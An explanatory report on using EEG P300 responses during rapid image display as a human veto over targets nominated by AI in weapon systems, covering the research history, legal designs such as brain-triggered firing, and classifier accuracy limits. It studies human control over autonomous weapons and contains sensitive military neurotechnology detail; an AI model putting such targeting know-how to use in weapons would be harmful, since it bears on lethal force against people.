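# Brain-signal target detection as a human veto over AI-selected targets

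## The signal, the display and the idea of a veto

A brain-signal veto is a proposed safeguard for weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to select targets. A person looks at the selected targets while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. A computer then stops an attack if the recording shows a particular response or, in another version, if it does not. The idea draws on laboratory work in which computers learned to tell, from brain activity alone, when a viewer had noticed something in a fast stream of pictures. It also draws on a debate about how people can keep control of weapons that act faster than they do.

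Suppose a drone is filming a road and the farms along it. Software marks forty objects in the video as enemy vehicles and proposes them for attack. An operator at a ground station, wearing a cap of electrodes, watches cropped pictures of the forty objects at five a second, so the whole set takes eight seconds. One picture shows a farm trailer that the software has mistaken for a rocket launcher. About a third of a second after the trailer appears, the operator's brain begins a response that none of the other pictures produces. A computer finds that response in the recording, traces it to the picture of the trailer and takes the trailer off the list without the operator pressing anything.

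The case is invented, and no armed force has said it works this way. But most of the parts exist, and researchers have studied some of them for decades.

### The parts of the system

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025), in *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, class it as non-invasive because it needs no surgery. But the skull dampens the voltages and every electrode picks up a lot of activity at once, so the signal is weak and cluttered.

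An event-related potential is the part of the EEG that follows a particular event, such as the appearance of a picture. Mathan, Ververs and colleagues (2006), in *Neurotechnology for Image Analysis*, put it at roughly 1 to 10 microvolts (millionths of a volt), against 10 to 100 microvolts for the background, and a blink or a twitch of the face can hide it completely. Psychologists traditionally showed the same thing many times and averaged the recordings, so that the background averaged out and the response remained. An operator with forty pictures to get through cannot look at each of them dozens of times, so the veto depends on single-trial detection, which means deciding from one response whether the viewer saw what they were looking for.

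The most relevant response here is the P300, a positive event-related potential that arises roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds after the viewer sees a certain kind of item. The item must be both rare and relevant to the viewer's task, so a golf course can produce a P300 in someone looking for golf courses but not much in someone looking for ships. Sajda, Pohlmeyer and colleagues (2010), in *In a Blink of an Eye and a Switch of a Transistor*, describe the P300 as an orienting response, a shift of attention that a stimulus can trigger. The signal carries little information about what the item was. Sajda and colleagues try to detect from the EEG when the viewer recognized something, not what they saw, and the computer uses the timing to identify which picture was on the screen. In the drone case, the recording could show that something about the trailer caught the operator's attention, but not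 what it was or whether the operator thought the trailer harmless.

Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) means showing images one after another in the same place, typically two to twenty a second. At these speeds viewers get little more than the gist of a scene. Sajda and colleagues give the example of an image flashed for 50 milliseconds, in which a person might recognize a car but perhaps not the model. *A review of rapid serial visual presentation-based brain-computer interfaces* (Lees, Dayan and colleagues, 2018) describes combining RSVP with EEG as a way for a person to pick relevant items out of a stream without any overt movement. A brain-computer interface here is any system that turns brain activity into an input for a machine.

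Sajda and colleagues give several reasons for using brain signals instead of a button press. Reaction times vary from trial to trial, so in a fast stream it can be hard to tell which picture a press refers to. Separating the decision from the movement may also make the work quicker and less tiring. Finally, a viewer who has to press may over-analyse the picture and so apply a stricter threshold than image sorting calls for. This last reason does not apply as easily to weapons, because extra analysis may be the whole reason for having a person decide whether a trailer is a rocket launcher.

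An AI system nominates an object when it proposes that object for attack, usually because image-recognition software has classified it as a type of military equipment or personnel. The proposal may go to a person for approval, or the weapon may act on it unless somebody objects. Enemark (2025), in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines a drone whose AI rapidly lists targets for a pilot. The list includes a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as an enemy threat, and the pilot overlooks the mistake in the rush. The aircraft is a wrong nomination, meaning a nominated object that may not lawfully be attacked or that the AI has misidentified.

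### Two meanings of "target"

The word "target" means different things in the laboratory and weapons literatures. In an RSVP study, it is whatever the experimenter has told the viewer to look for. Mathan and colleagues asked volunteers to find three golf courses, an oil storage depot and an oil tanker in satellite imagery, and all five were "targets" in this sense. To a soldier or a lawyer, a target is something that somebody means to attack. This report calls the first a search target and the second, when an AI system has proposed it, a nominated object.

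Treating the two as the same makes the evidence for a veto look stronger than it is. A report that EEG "detects targets" accurately may mean only that viewers' brains responded differently to golf courses and to other scenery. In the drone case, all forty pictures show nominated objects, so nomination cannot make one of them stand out. What a brain response means depends on the operator's instructions. If the operator was told to look for wrong nominations, a response is a reason to stop the attack, but if the operator was told to look for real enemy vehicles, the lack of a response should stop it.

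### From image sorting to military research

Healy and Smeaton, in *Optimising the Number of Channels in EEG-Augmented Image Search*, trace the underlying brain response to work by Sutton and colleagues in 1965. Mathan and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which Thorpe and colleagues showed volunteers nature scenes for 20 milliseconds each and found an EEG response to scenes with animals in them within 150 milliseconds of the scene appearing.

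Image-sorting systems followed about ten years later. *Cortically coupled computer vision for rapid image search* (Gerson, Parra and Sajda, June 2006) described a system that read the viewer's EEG in real time during RSVP and reordered the images according to the responses it found. Healy and Smeaton call this the seminal work in the area. The system's task was to separate forest pictures with a person in them from those without one.

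The Honeywell group was working on the same problem, and Mathan (2006) presented its approach at a computing conference in Montreal that April. According to Mathan and colleagues, most intelligence imagery went unexamined because there were too few skilled analysts to look at it. So they wanted triage, a fast first pass that catches nearly everything of interest, along with some false positives, and leaves fewer images to study carefully.

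The method was built to find targets quickly in large images, as their experiment shows. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US, supplied a large image of a peninsula, cut into 783 small pictures. Six graduate students watched the pictures, most of them at 75 milliseconds each, a rate that covers the full set in just under a minute. They also pressed a key whenever they saw a search target. Software combined the EEG with the key presses, giving the EEG twice the weight, and mapped the places most likely to contain a target. Seventeen Honeywell engineers and scientists searched the same image with an ordinary zoom-and-pan program. On average, the RSVP group reached 80% of the search targets in 1.33 minutes, and the comparison group took 7.20 minutes.

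That is a large gain, but it should be discounted somewhat because the two groups were different people and the RSVP time covers only the sweeps through the pictures. It leaves out the training session and the closer look at flagged areas that is supposed to follow triage. The volunteers were also pressing keys, so the result can't be credited to the EEG alone. Two of the six never got beyond 80% in two sweeps, partly because some objects lay at the edge of a picture, away from where the viewer was looking. An analyst can tolerate such misses because a missed tanker is still in the archive and another sweep may find it.

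By 2010 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding the Columbia work. MIT Technology Review described a prototype, built with a DARPA grant, in which a viewer wearing an electrode cap watched video at ten times normal speed and the system set flagged images aside for closer examination. Sajda and colleagues described two ways to divide the work between the viewer and computer vision. In one, the viewer's brain responses came first, and software then looked for more images like those that had interested the viewer. In the other, software that already had some description of the object ranked the images first, and the viewer's EEG reordered the best candidates. This second design is a precursor of the drone case, because a machine makes the selection and a human brain response revises it. However, its output is the order in which an analyst examines the images. DARPA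 also funded a threat-warning system in which a watcher's EEG screened a machine's detections.

The US Army ran a longer programme. *Cognition and Neuroergonomics Collaborative Technology Alliance Final Report* (Touryan and Lee, 2021) covers ten years of neuroscience at the Army Research Laboratory and its partners, from June 2010 to May 2020, including work on RSVP and the P300. In one virtual-world task, the researchers pooled brain responses from several people and ranked the objects those people had looked at. Motorcycles ranked near the top for the group searching for motorcycles, and Humvees for the group searching for Humvees. AFCEA, the publisher of a defence-technology magazine, reported on an Army experiment in which soldiers in EEG caps travelled through a simulated city looking for anything out of place, such as a man with a weapon. The researchers hoped that P300 responses might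 help software recognise such anomalies. This work went beyond satellite photographs but still used the signal to flag things for closer inspection.

All of this is still research. Mantellassi and Madziwa judge that the military use of neurotechnology is in its very early stages, with much of the work confined to laboratories in a few countries.

### Connecting the signal to a weapon

Writers on autonomous weapons describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. A human is in the loop when the weapon attacks only on that person's command. A human is on the loop when the weapon can attack by itself but a person supervises it and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the weapon can attack without anyone's involvement.

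A veto belongs to the second arrangement, and its weakness is how little time it allows. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers a weapon that makes the final choice of target itself, while a person can override it, but only very briefly. Under what conditions can that person use the override? It may be worth little if the missile is launched before anyone has understood the picture.

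In an interview with Breaking Defense (2017), James Christensen of the US Air Force Research Laboratory said that humans would stay on the loop, but that autonomous systems would decide so fast that the systems would have to respond to the operator's intent as much as to overt actions. Breaking Defense described this as a weapon that reacts when the operator's brain forms the intention to use a control, before the hand has moved. Such a weapon would detect a person's decision early, whereas a P300 is a reaction to a picture and can occur whether or not the person has decided anything.

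The distinction is central to Koecke's *Merging man and machine* (2025), the most detailed treatment of brain-controlled weapons in the legal literature. Koecke describes two hypothetical designs, both involving a soldier with a neural implant and an unmanned ground vehicle carrying a machine gun. In Mode A, the soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, identifies someone who may lawfully be attacked and imagines pressing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the imagined movement and lets the gun fire. This is an active brain-computer interface, meaning that it responds to a command the user forms deliberately. It saves the time a hand movement would take but doesn't change how the soldier decides.

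Mode B is a reactive brain-computer interface, which acts on the brain's response to a stimulus. The soldier watches the vehicle's surroundings by RSVP to spot lawful targets. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after a target appears, the soldier's brain responds, and the system turns that response directly into an order to fire. According to Koecke, this happens before the soldier is aware of having seen anything. The soldier can switch the whole system off at any time but cannot cancel a particular shot, which is largely why Koecke finds Mode B unlawful and Mode A lawful.

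Mode B uses the evoked response to fire, whereas a brain-signal veto would use it to stop an attack. Both could use the same display and classifier, but their errors would have different consequences. If a stray response triggers the detector in Mode B, the gun shoots at somebody the soldier never recognised as an enemy. Under a veto designed to detect wrong nominations, the same error calls off an attack that might have been legitimate. A missed response in Mode B leaves the gun silent and does bystanders no harm, but under the veto it lets the attack on the farm trailer go ahead. Koecke's objection that Mode B leaves no room for a veto cannot simply be transferred to a system whose purpose is to supply one, but it does raise the question of whether a reaction the operator did not choose to have can count as that operator's veto.

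Enemark examines a proposal that comes closer to the veto in purpose, though not in mechanism. It concerns the "Loyal Wingman", an armed drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter. US Air Force plans envisage up to five such drones per jet, with the pilot managing them and AI doing much of the rest. Because a pilot might fail to keep up, one proposed remedy is a brain-computer interface. The reasoning is that the brain reacts faster than the body moves, so a connected pilot could more quickly override a missile launch against an airliner that the AI had mistaken for a threat. A 2020 RAND Corporation study, which Enemark cites, predicted that such interfaces might become the only way for humans to stay effectively engaged in decisions at machine speed. Enemark grants the possible benefit to civilians but concludes that the ethical drawbacks outweigh it.

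The suggestion is about bandwidth and reaction time in general. Enemark doesn't discuss the P300 or RSVP, and imagines data flowing into the pilot's brain as well as out of it. The pilot still has to notice the mistake and want to stop the launch, and a faster link shortens the time after that. The drone case requires more of the technology, because the computer is supposed to detect the noticing itself.

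### What has been published on a veto of this kind

No one appears to have published a test of the exact arrangement in the drone case, where AI nominations are shown by RSVP and an EEG response blocks an attack. No one seems to have published a detailed proposal for one either. Such work may exist unnoticed, because the relevant research is scattered across neuroscience, engineering and law, and militaries do not publish everything they try. Two related lines of research do exist.

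One approach uses a different brain signal, the error-related potential, which can appear in people's EEG when they watch a machine make a mistake. In *Warfare at the speed of thought*, Gielas (2025) reports that experimenters have used such signals to correct the behaviour of robots and AI systems through reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system adjusts to feedback on its actions. Gielas sees this as a possible additional way to keep autonomous military systems in line with human intentions, and describes the methods as at an early stage. Because the feedback arrives after the machine has acted, it could improve the next decision but would come too late to halt a weapon already released.

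The other is a laboratory study that comes close to the veto. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) has a co-author from the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a simulated landscape as if from a drone flying over it. Objects came into view one at a time. A marker appeared over each, red if an AI system classed the object as a target and blue if not, and the volunteer had two and a half seconds to agree or disagree by pressing a button. The volunteers knew that the AI could be wrong. Half the session was in simulated darkness. The analysis used data from 17 people.

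The researchers then combined these individuals into imaginary teams and compared majority votes on the button presses with decisions based only on EEG recorded around the moment the marker appeared. In the dark, when the AI was wrong, the majority vote of eight-person teams was right 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, because people were following the AI's mistakes. The EEG-based decision was right 68.3% of the time. Baker and colleagues infer that the volunteers' visual systems had registered the object correctly even when the volunteers then pressed the wrong button. They propose an "Implicit Dissent" channel, which would compare a team's stated decision with what its brain activity suggests and, on detecting a dangerous mismatch, trigger a "safety interlock" or prompt the team to reconsider.

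An interlock set off by unspoken disagreement with an AI system is very nearly a brain-signal veto. The best argument for building one is the finding that brain activity may hold information the button press has lost. The results are less encouraging for a single operator with a live weapon. With eight people, the EEG verdict was still wrong almost a third of the time, and with two people its accuracy fell to 60.7%. The best individual, pressing a button, did better than either, at 82.6%. The researchers decoded the EEG afterwards from recordings, so no brain response stopped anything during the experiment. The experiment also involved no weapon, and the volunteers had 2.5 seconds for each object, more than twelve times as long as the operator in the drone case gets for each picture.

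## How one brain response becomes a yes or a no

In the drone case, the computer receives a continuous signal from each electrode while forty pictures go by. To take the farm trailer off the list, it has to find the part of the signals that corresponds to the trailer's picture, reduce it to a single number and compare that with a cut-off. The settings for these steps come from earlier recordings, usually of the same operator, so the result depends on how closely those recordings match the operator's state on the day.

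### From electrodes to a score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark Dataset for RSVP-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces*, recorded 64 volunteers looking for people in street photographs, keeping 250 voltage readings a second from each of 64 electrodes. The display software added a marker to the recording whenever a new picture appeared. The later steps all depend on that marker, because the computer looks for the P300 at a fixed delay after the picture appears. A moving scene may have no such moment to mark.

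The computer then filters the signal. The P300 is a slow wave, so Zhang and colleagues kept only activity between 2 and 30 cycles a second. This removes the slow drift of the electrodes and most of the hum from mains power, but not blinks, which are about as slow as the P300.

Next, the computer cuts out a window of the brain signal for each picture, starting when the picture appears and ending half a second to a second later. The drone operator sees five pictures a second, so a one-second window for the trailer also includes the brain's reactions to the next four pictures.

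The response inside the window is faint. In Zhang and colleagues' recordings, the P300 peaked at about 3 microvolts when averaged over all the volunteers. Averaging over repeated showings reduces random noise only in proportion to the square root of their number, so it would take a hundred showings to bring 20 microvolts of noise down to 2, and the drone operator sees each picture once. The researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the voltage at one electrode separated search targets from other pictures. The best figure for an electrode at the back of the head was 0.07, about a third of a second after the picture appeared.

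The computer has to combine weak evidence from many electrodes and many moments. In *Spatial Filtering Pipeline Evaluation of Cortically Coupled Computer Vision System*, Wang, Healy and colleagues (2019) used 32 electrodes and one-second windows, which gave them 8,000 voltages per picture. They had at most 324 examples of search targets per person for the computer to learn from. With so many numbers and so few examples, a program can easily find a pattern that fits the examples by accident and fails on new pictures.

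Spatial filtering cuts the numbers down. A spatial filter adds the electrodes together, each with its own weight, so that the brain activity of interest adds up and some of the rest cancels out. One widely used method, xDAWN, treats the whole recording as a sum:

$$X = DA + N$$

Here $X$ is the recorded voltage, $D$ marks the moments when search targets appeared, $A$ is the response that each of them evokes, and $N$ is everything else. The method estimates $A$ and then looks for the electrode weights $u$ that make the evoked response as large as possible relative to the whole recording:

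$$\hat{u}=\arg\max_{u}\frac{u^{\top}\hat{A}^{\top}D^{\top}D\hat{A}\,u}{u^{\top}X^{\top}X\,u}$$

The fraction divides the power of the estimated response after weighting by the power of everything the electrodes picked up. A few of these weighted combinations of electrodes can replace the full set.

A classifier, the program that sorts responses into two kinds, then turns the window into a score. The simplest common choice is a linear discriminant, which multiplies each voltage by a weight and adds up the results:

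$$s=\sum_{n}\sum_{t}w(n,t)\,r(n,t)+b$$

In this formula $r(n,t)$ is the voltage at electrode $n$ (or in combination $n$, after spatial filtering) at time $t$ after the picture appeared, $w(n,t)$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. The training step chooses the weights that maximise

$$J(w)=\frac{w^{\top}S_B\,w}{w^{\top}S_W\,w}$$

where $S_B$ measures how far apart the average responses to the two kinds of picture are, and $S_W$ measures how much responses to the same kind of picture vary. The solution is proportional to $S_W^{-1}(m_1-m_0)$, with $m_1$ the average response to search targets and $m_0$ the average response to other pictures. In practice, this gives most weight to the places and moments where the two averages differ, and less where the background is noisy.

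*EEGNet* (Lawhern, Solon and colleagues, 2018) replaced these separate steps with a small neural network that learns them together. The first layer learns which frequencies to keep, and the next learns spatial filters for each frequency band. Later layers summarise about half a second of activity in each band and combine the summaries. The two versions tested on P300 data have roughly 1,100 and 2,300 adjustable numbers, compared with 174,000 in a larger network. The small size matters because a single person supplies few training examples.

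The last step is to apply a threshold. *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (Ries, Gibson and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a linear score, with anything above zero counted as a search target. When volunteers looked for armed soldiers in video-game scenes, the soldiers that most people spotted produced high scores, while small, distant or half-hidden soldiers produced lower ones. The latest responses also tended to come from soldiers who were hard to see. If wrong nominations tend to be objects that are hard to make out, the detector will be weakest on the pictures where a veto is most needed.

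### Hits, false alarms and AUC

Suppose an operator views 1,000 pictures, of which 20 show a search target. The detector flags 18 of the 20, a hit rate of 90%. It also flags 98 of the other 980, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Only 16% of the 116 flagged pictures show a search target, because pictures without one are far more common.

This detector's plain accuracy, the share of all pictures it sorts correctly, is 90%. A detector that never flags anything would score 98%. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of non-target pictures the detector correctly leaves unflagged. By that measure, this detector scores 90% and one that never flags anything scores 50%.

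Moving the threshold changes both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. For example, if two search targets score 5 and 2, and three other pictures score 4, 1 and 0, a detector with a threshold of 4.5 catches one search target and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 1.5, it catches both and raises one false alarm. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random search target scores higher than a random other picture, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example, the search target scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

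A veto has to use a single threshold, and the AUC alone doesn't determine how many errors it will make there. The figures below estimate those errors from the AUC by assuming that the scores for both kinds of picture follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| AUC | Hit rate at 10% false alarms | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 92% | 63% |
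| 0.90 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 6% |

### Results in good conditions

In 2008, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published an experiment that had begun under a DARPA contract. Volunteers searched a satellite image of London for planes the researchers had pasted in. Small clips of the image went by at 12 a second, in bursts of 49 clips lasting about four seconds. Each burst contained one plane or none, and afterwards the volunteer pressed a button to report whether there had been one. The classifier's task was made easier because the planes were always whole and never appeared within half a second of the start or end of a burst, and because the volunteers started each burst themselves.

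The classifier's median AUC was 0.97 when the researchers trained and tested it on different parts of one session, but fell to 0.87 when they trained it on one session and ran it live in another.

The researchers also looked at bursts in which a plane had appeared but the volunteer had answered "no". There were many of these, and one volunteer missed 192 of about 300 planes. The classifier still had a median AUC of 0.83 on these bursts. This is encouraging for a veto because it suggests that the EEG can contain a sign of the target even when the person fails to report it. But it doesn't prove that the volunteers were unaware of the planes, since they answered only at the end of the burst and some may have glimpsed a plane and then doubted it.

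That signal would also be hard to use. By the same rough conversion as in the table, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to detecting about half of the missed planes at a 10% false-alarm rate, with about five false alarms in every burst. The AUC for missed planes was only 0.61 in one of the eight test sessions and 0.50 in another.

Zhang and colleagues' dataset is broader, with 64 volunteers who saw ten pictures a second. Between 1% and 4% of the pictures showed a person. The researchers trained a linear classifier on one ten-minute block for each volunteer and tested it on the next. The AUC rose as the computer waited longer, from 0.68 with the first 200 milliseconds after each picture to 0.81 with 300, 0.88 with 400 and 0.91 with 500. Windows beyond 600 milliseconds brought no significant gain. So even if the calculation were instant, the computer couldn't give a good answer until about half a second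 after the trailer appears, and by then the drone operator has seen two more pictures.

The choice of method matters less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues showed nine people six pictures a second, with search targets such as planes, wind farms and parrots. Adding the xDAWN spatial filter to a linear discriminant raised the mean AUC only from 0.920 to 0.923. It helped logistic regression, another linear classifier, much more, raising its AUC from 0.885 to 0.927. A different spatial filter, often used to detect imagined movements, gave worse results than no filter. In Lawhern and colleagues' P300 tests, EEGNet did better than a method built on xDAWN but no better than the much larger neural network.

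In Lawhern and colleagues' study, volunteers pressed a button when they saw a person or a vehicle. In one trained network, the researchers found a filter that matched the P300 and another that showed activity over the part of the brain that controls the right hand. The AUC was 0.905 with the whole network, 0.875 without the P300 filter and 0.833 without either filter. Some of the score may therefore have come from preparing to press the button, which would be a problem for a system meant to work without a press. However, Zhang and colleagues cite the 2006 work by Gerson, Parra and Sajda as evidence that performance is similar with and without a press.

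### A different person, day or search

Calibration means recording a person's responses to pictures whose content is already known, so that the computer can set its weights for that person. In *A Temporal-Spectral Fusion Transformer with Subject-Specific Adapter for Enhancing RSVP-BCI Decoding*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain that EEG varies between people and over time because of differences in mental state, head shape and brain function. Most classifiers therefore need labelled recordings from each new user on the day of use. In *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Solon, Lawhern and colleagues (2019) add that spatial filters can quickly become a poor match for the signal when electrodes sit in slightly different places, as they do each time someone puts the cap on.

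The loss from one session to the next can be large. In the San Diego experiment, one volunteer had an AUC of 0.90 within a session and 0.56 in the later test, barely better than guessing. An armed force therefore couldn't assume that an operator who calibrated well one day would still have a working veto the next. It would need to check each time, using pictures whose content it already knew.

Classifiers also perform worse on a new person. Zhang and colleagues classified each volunteer's responses by a vote among classifiers trained on the other 63 volunteers. The AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.91 with the volunteer's own calibration.

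Awais, Ward and Healy got a lower figure with EEGNet in *Enhancing Subject-Independent P300 Classification in RSVP-Based BCIs with Deep Learning*. They trained it on 19 people and tested it on a twentieth, repeating this for each person. The mean AUC was 0.767, with individual results from 0.57 to 0.86. More training data helped slowly, as the mean was already 0.722 with data from only five people. Adjusting the network with 30% of the new person's own data raised the mean to 0.813, but the person with the worst result stayed at 0.57. The veto might therefore hardly work for some people, and a group average would hide this.

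Changing the search target is a further difficulty. The San Diego researchers had hoped that a classifier would work for any target, because the brain response might reflect the act of noticing rather than the thing noticed. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*. They recorded 71 people in three groups. One looked for planes in satellite images, another for cars in drone pictures, and the third for people in street scenes. The researchers trained each classifier on one group and tested it on the other two, so both the person and the search task were new to it.

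From EEG alone, their classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 85%, depending on the pair of tasks. All the results were well above the 50% expected from guessing, which partly supports the hope of a general "noticing" signal. But the signal carried over better from some searches than from others. On the drone pictures, a classifier trained on the satellite search scored 84%, and one trained on the street scenes scored 79%.

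The same study also tested the linear method that Gerson and colleagues introduced in 2006, which scored between 73% and 82%. The best newer EEG classifier on each pair of tasks beat it by about three to five percentage points. Better software has helped, but the 2006 method could already detect most of what was readable in these recordings.

Li and colleagues got a larger improvement by also giving the computer the pictures. Their full system, which adds an image-recognition model and a written prompt naming the search target, scored 83% to 89%. The image model without EEG scored 79% to 87% and did better than the EEG-only classifier on five of the six pairs of tasks. Adding EEG to the image model raised its score by 1 to 6.5 percentage points.

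The source of the accuracy matters for a human veto, though not for sorting photographs. The image model is a second machine judging the same picture as the AI that nominated the object, so if both mistake the trailer for a rocket launcher, the image model could outweigh a correct response from the operator. The EEG-only figures are therefore a better measure of what the person contributes.

Even the full system would make many errors when search targets are rare. In these experiments, about 4% of the pictures showed a target. The full system's balanced accuracy on the drone pictures was roughly 86%. At that accuracy, if the error rate were the same for pictures with and without a target, 1,000 pictures would produce 34 hits, 6 misses and 134 false alarms.

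Eye tracking could also be added, and it has the advantage that its data come from the operator. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, recorded EEG, gaze position and pupil size from 43 people who looked for two kinds of object at once. The computer sorted each picture into one of three classes, so guessing would give 33%. Across three tasks, balanced accuracy was between 64% and 69% with EEG alone, and between 69% and 74% with the eye data added. The lowest figures came from the task of telling civil from non-civil aircraft. The classifiers had calibration data from each person, so the gain doesn't show that eye tracking can replace calibration.

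### A busy, tired or moving operator

Most of these volunteers had no other task, but military operators often have several screens to watch. Ries and colleagues tested the effect of divided attention. Ten volunteers looked for people in a stream of pictures shown at five a second, then watched two such streams together, timed so that no two pictures appeared at the same instant. The mean AUC fell from 0.796 with one stream to 0.689 with two, which by the rough conversion lowers the hit rate from about 45% to 28% at a 10% false-alarm rate. The volunteers saw twice as many pictures in the same time, but extra misses matter more in a veto than in image sorting.

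A lighter second task did not lower the AUC for the pictures. When the volunteers also had to press a key whenever a green dot appeared on a map, the AUC was 0.838, compared with 0.837 for the pictures alone. But their hit rate on the map task fell from 91.3% to 86.6%. So even when the EEG score is stable, the operator may be neglecting another task.

Mental effort can also change the brain response itself. Solon and colleagues analysed recordings of 16 men who looked for a letter T among Ls while listening to spoken digits. In the hardest condition, they had to compare each new digit with the one two places back. Their P300 responses were smaller on average and later than when they searched in silence. The output of a neural network trained on three other experiments showed the same changes. A classifier calibrated on a relaxed operator could therefore give lower scores when the operator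 is under mental load, even if the operator still notices the trailer.

There is less evidence on fatigue, because experimenters usually try to prevent it. Zhang and colleagues showed volunteers pictures in ten-second sequences, letting them pause between sequences and rest for about five minutes between blocks. They left the effect of rest time for later work. The San Diego researchers warned that watching so many small clips could tire the eyes and mind, and that the necessary breaks would slow the search. Neither group measured how far the scores would fall over a shift of several hours.

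Even a twitch of the face can hide the P300, so the good results come mostly from people who kept still. Zhang and colleagues asked their volunteers to blink only between sequences, and the eye-tracking study used a chin rest. Awais and colleagues got their mean AUC of 0.767 using only the blocks in which people kept still, though the dataset also includes blocks in which people moved on instruction.

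Researchers can also leave out bad recordings. Lawhern and colleagues dropped 3 of 18 volunteers because their data were too noisy, and Wang and colleagues rejected responses contaminated by eye movements. But if the operator of a veto system coughs just as the trailer appears, the system must still either attack the trailer or not, so its designers must decide beforehand whether an unreadable response stops the attack.

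## Faster images and closely spaced targets

At five pictures a second, the drone operator gets through the forty nominated objects in eight seconds. Ten a second would take four, which could matter if a weapon is already on its way. But a faster stream weakens the veto in three ways. The operator has less time to see each picture. The brain's responses to neighbouring pictures overlap more in the recording. Search targets also fall closer together in time, which makes the operator more likely to miss one that follows soon after another, an effect psychologists call the attentional blink.

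### Less time for each picture

A new picture in the same place interrupts the brain's processing of the one before it, an effect known as masking. In *Speed of Rapid Serial Visual Presentation of Pictures, Numbers and Words*, Lees, McCullagh and colleagues (2019) roughly estimate that a stream could show at most about 20 pictures a second. Signals need about 10 milliseconds for each stage of the visual system, and recognition probably takes at least five stages plus some feedback between them, so recognition in under 50 milliseconds is unlikely.

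Masking also weakens the brain signal for items that people recognise. In *The Attentional Blink Reveals Serial Working Memory Encoding* (Craston, Wyble and colleagues, 2009), volunteers looked for a single letter in a stream of digits running at about 21 items a second. The digits masked some letters more strongly than others because of their shapes. The 11 people in the analysis identified 86% of the easy letters and 67% of the hard ones. For correctly identified letters, the P300 averaged 9.7 microvolts for easy letters and 7.8 for hard ones. A faster stream could therefore worsen the detector's existing weakness with objects that are hard to see.

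### Overlapping responses

The P300 can last until about 600 milliseconds after a picture appears. At ten pictures a second, six more pictures have appeared by then, and each sets off a response of its own. If these responses simply add together, the recorded voltage at time $t$ is

$$x(t)=\sum_{j}a_j(t-j\Delta)+n(t)$$

where $a_j$ is the brain's response to picture $j$, $\Delta$ is the time between pictures and $n$ is everything else the electrode picks up. With $\Delta$ at 100 milliseconds, the voltage 400 milliseconds after the trailer appears contains more than the trailer's own response. It also contains the response to the next picture at 300 milliseconds, to the one after that at 200, and to the picture before the trailer at 500.

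When brain responses overlap, it is harder to match each one to its picture. At ten pictures a second, a response to the trailer that comes 100 milliseconds late looks like an on-time response to the next picture, so the veto might spare the wrong object. At two pictures a second, the response would have to be half a second late to cause the same confusion.

Some overlap remains even in a moderately slow stream. *EEGFaceSem* (2026) describes a dataset in which each picture stayed on the screen for half a second, yet the recording windows could still contain responses to neighbouring pictures. In *Target-Related Alpha Attenuation in a Brain-Computer Interface Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Calibration*, Klee, Memmott and colleagues (2022) compared streams of one and four letters a second, chosen so that the brain's processing of successive letters would overlap only in the faster stream.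 Their main measure was the alpha rhythm, an oscillation of roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second that weakens when a person attends to something they see. In 12 volunteers, it weakened after target letters at both speeds, but significantly less at four letters a second. The researchers had predicted this because of the overlap, although the shorter time each letter was shown could also have contributed.

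The display's flicker also adds a rhythm to the EEG. Klee and colleagues avoided the more common rate of five letters a second because its flicker can produce a false peak at ten cycles a second, in the middle of the alpha range.

### How much accuracy falls

Lees and colleagues directly tested how presentation speed affects a detector. Fifteen people searched through 4,500 images in one session, split equally among pictures, three-digit numbers and common three-letter words. One image in ten was a target. In the picture runs, the targets were dalmatians, motorbikes, helicopters, starfish and candlesticks, and the other pictures showed anything from animals to food. Each image stayed on the screen for 100 to 200, 200 to 300 or 300 to 400 milliseconds, with no gap before the next. The exact time varied at random within each band, partly to stop the brain's rhythms from synchronizing with the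 display.

The researchers trained a separate linear classifier for each combination of speed and image type on half of the responses and tested it on the other half. The AUC was significantly higher in the slowest band than in the fastest, but the middle band did not differ significantly from the slowest. The P300 was also smaller at faster speeds. For pictures and numbers in the fastest band, the average response barely showed a positive peak between 300 and 400 milliseconds.

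The effect of speed on detection depended on what people were looking at. In the fastest band, words gave a higher AUC than pictures or numbers, and numbers did worst. Lees and colleagues suggest that a viewer has to keep three separate digits in mind to find a number but only one meaning to find a word, though this is a guess because they did not measure mental effort. The result does show that no single speed limit applies to every search. Drone operators look at pictures, and a trailer that resembles a rocket launcher is probably harder to pick out than a dalmatian among pictures of food.

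Despite these losses, Lees and colleagues report an average AUC of about 0.9 for each type of image, and they expect some people could cope with faster streams. They acknowledge as a weakness of their design that some "fast" and "medium" images differed by only a few milliseconds, because the bands met at 200 milliseconds. That would tend to blur a difference between neighbouring bands rather than create one.

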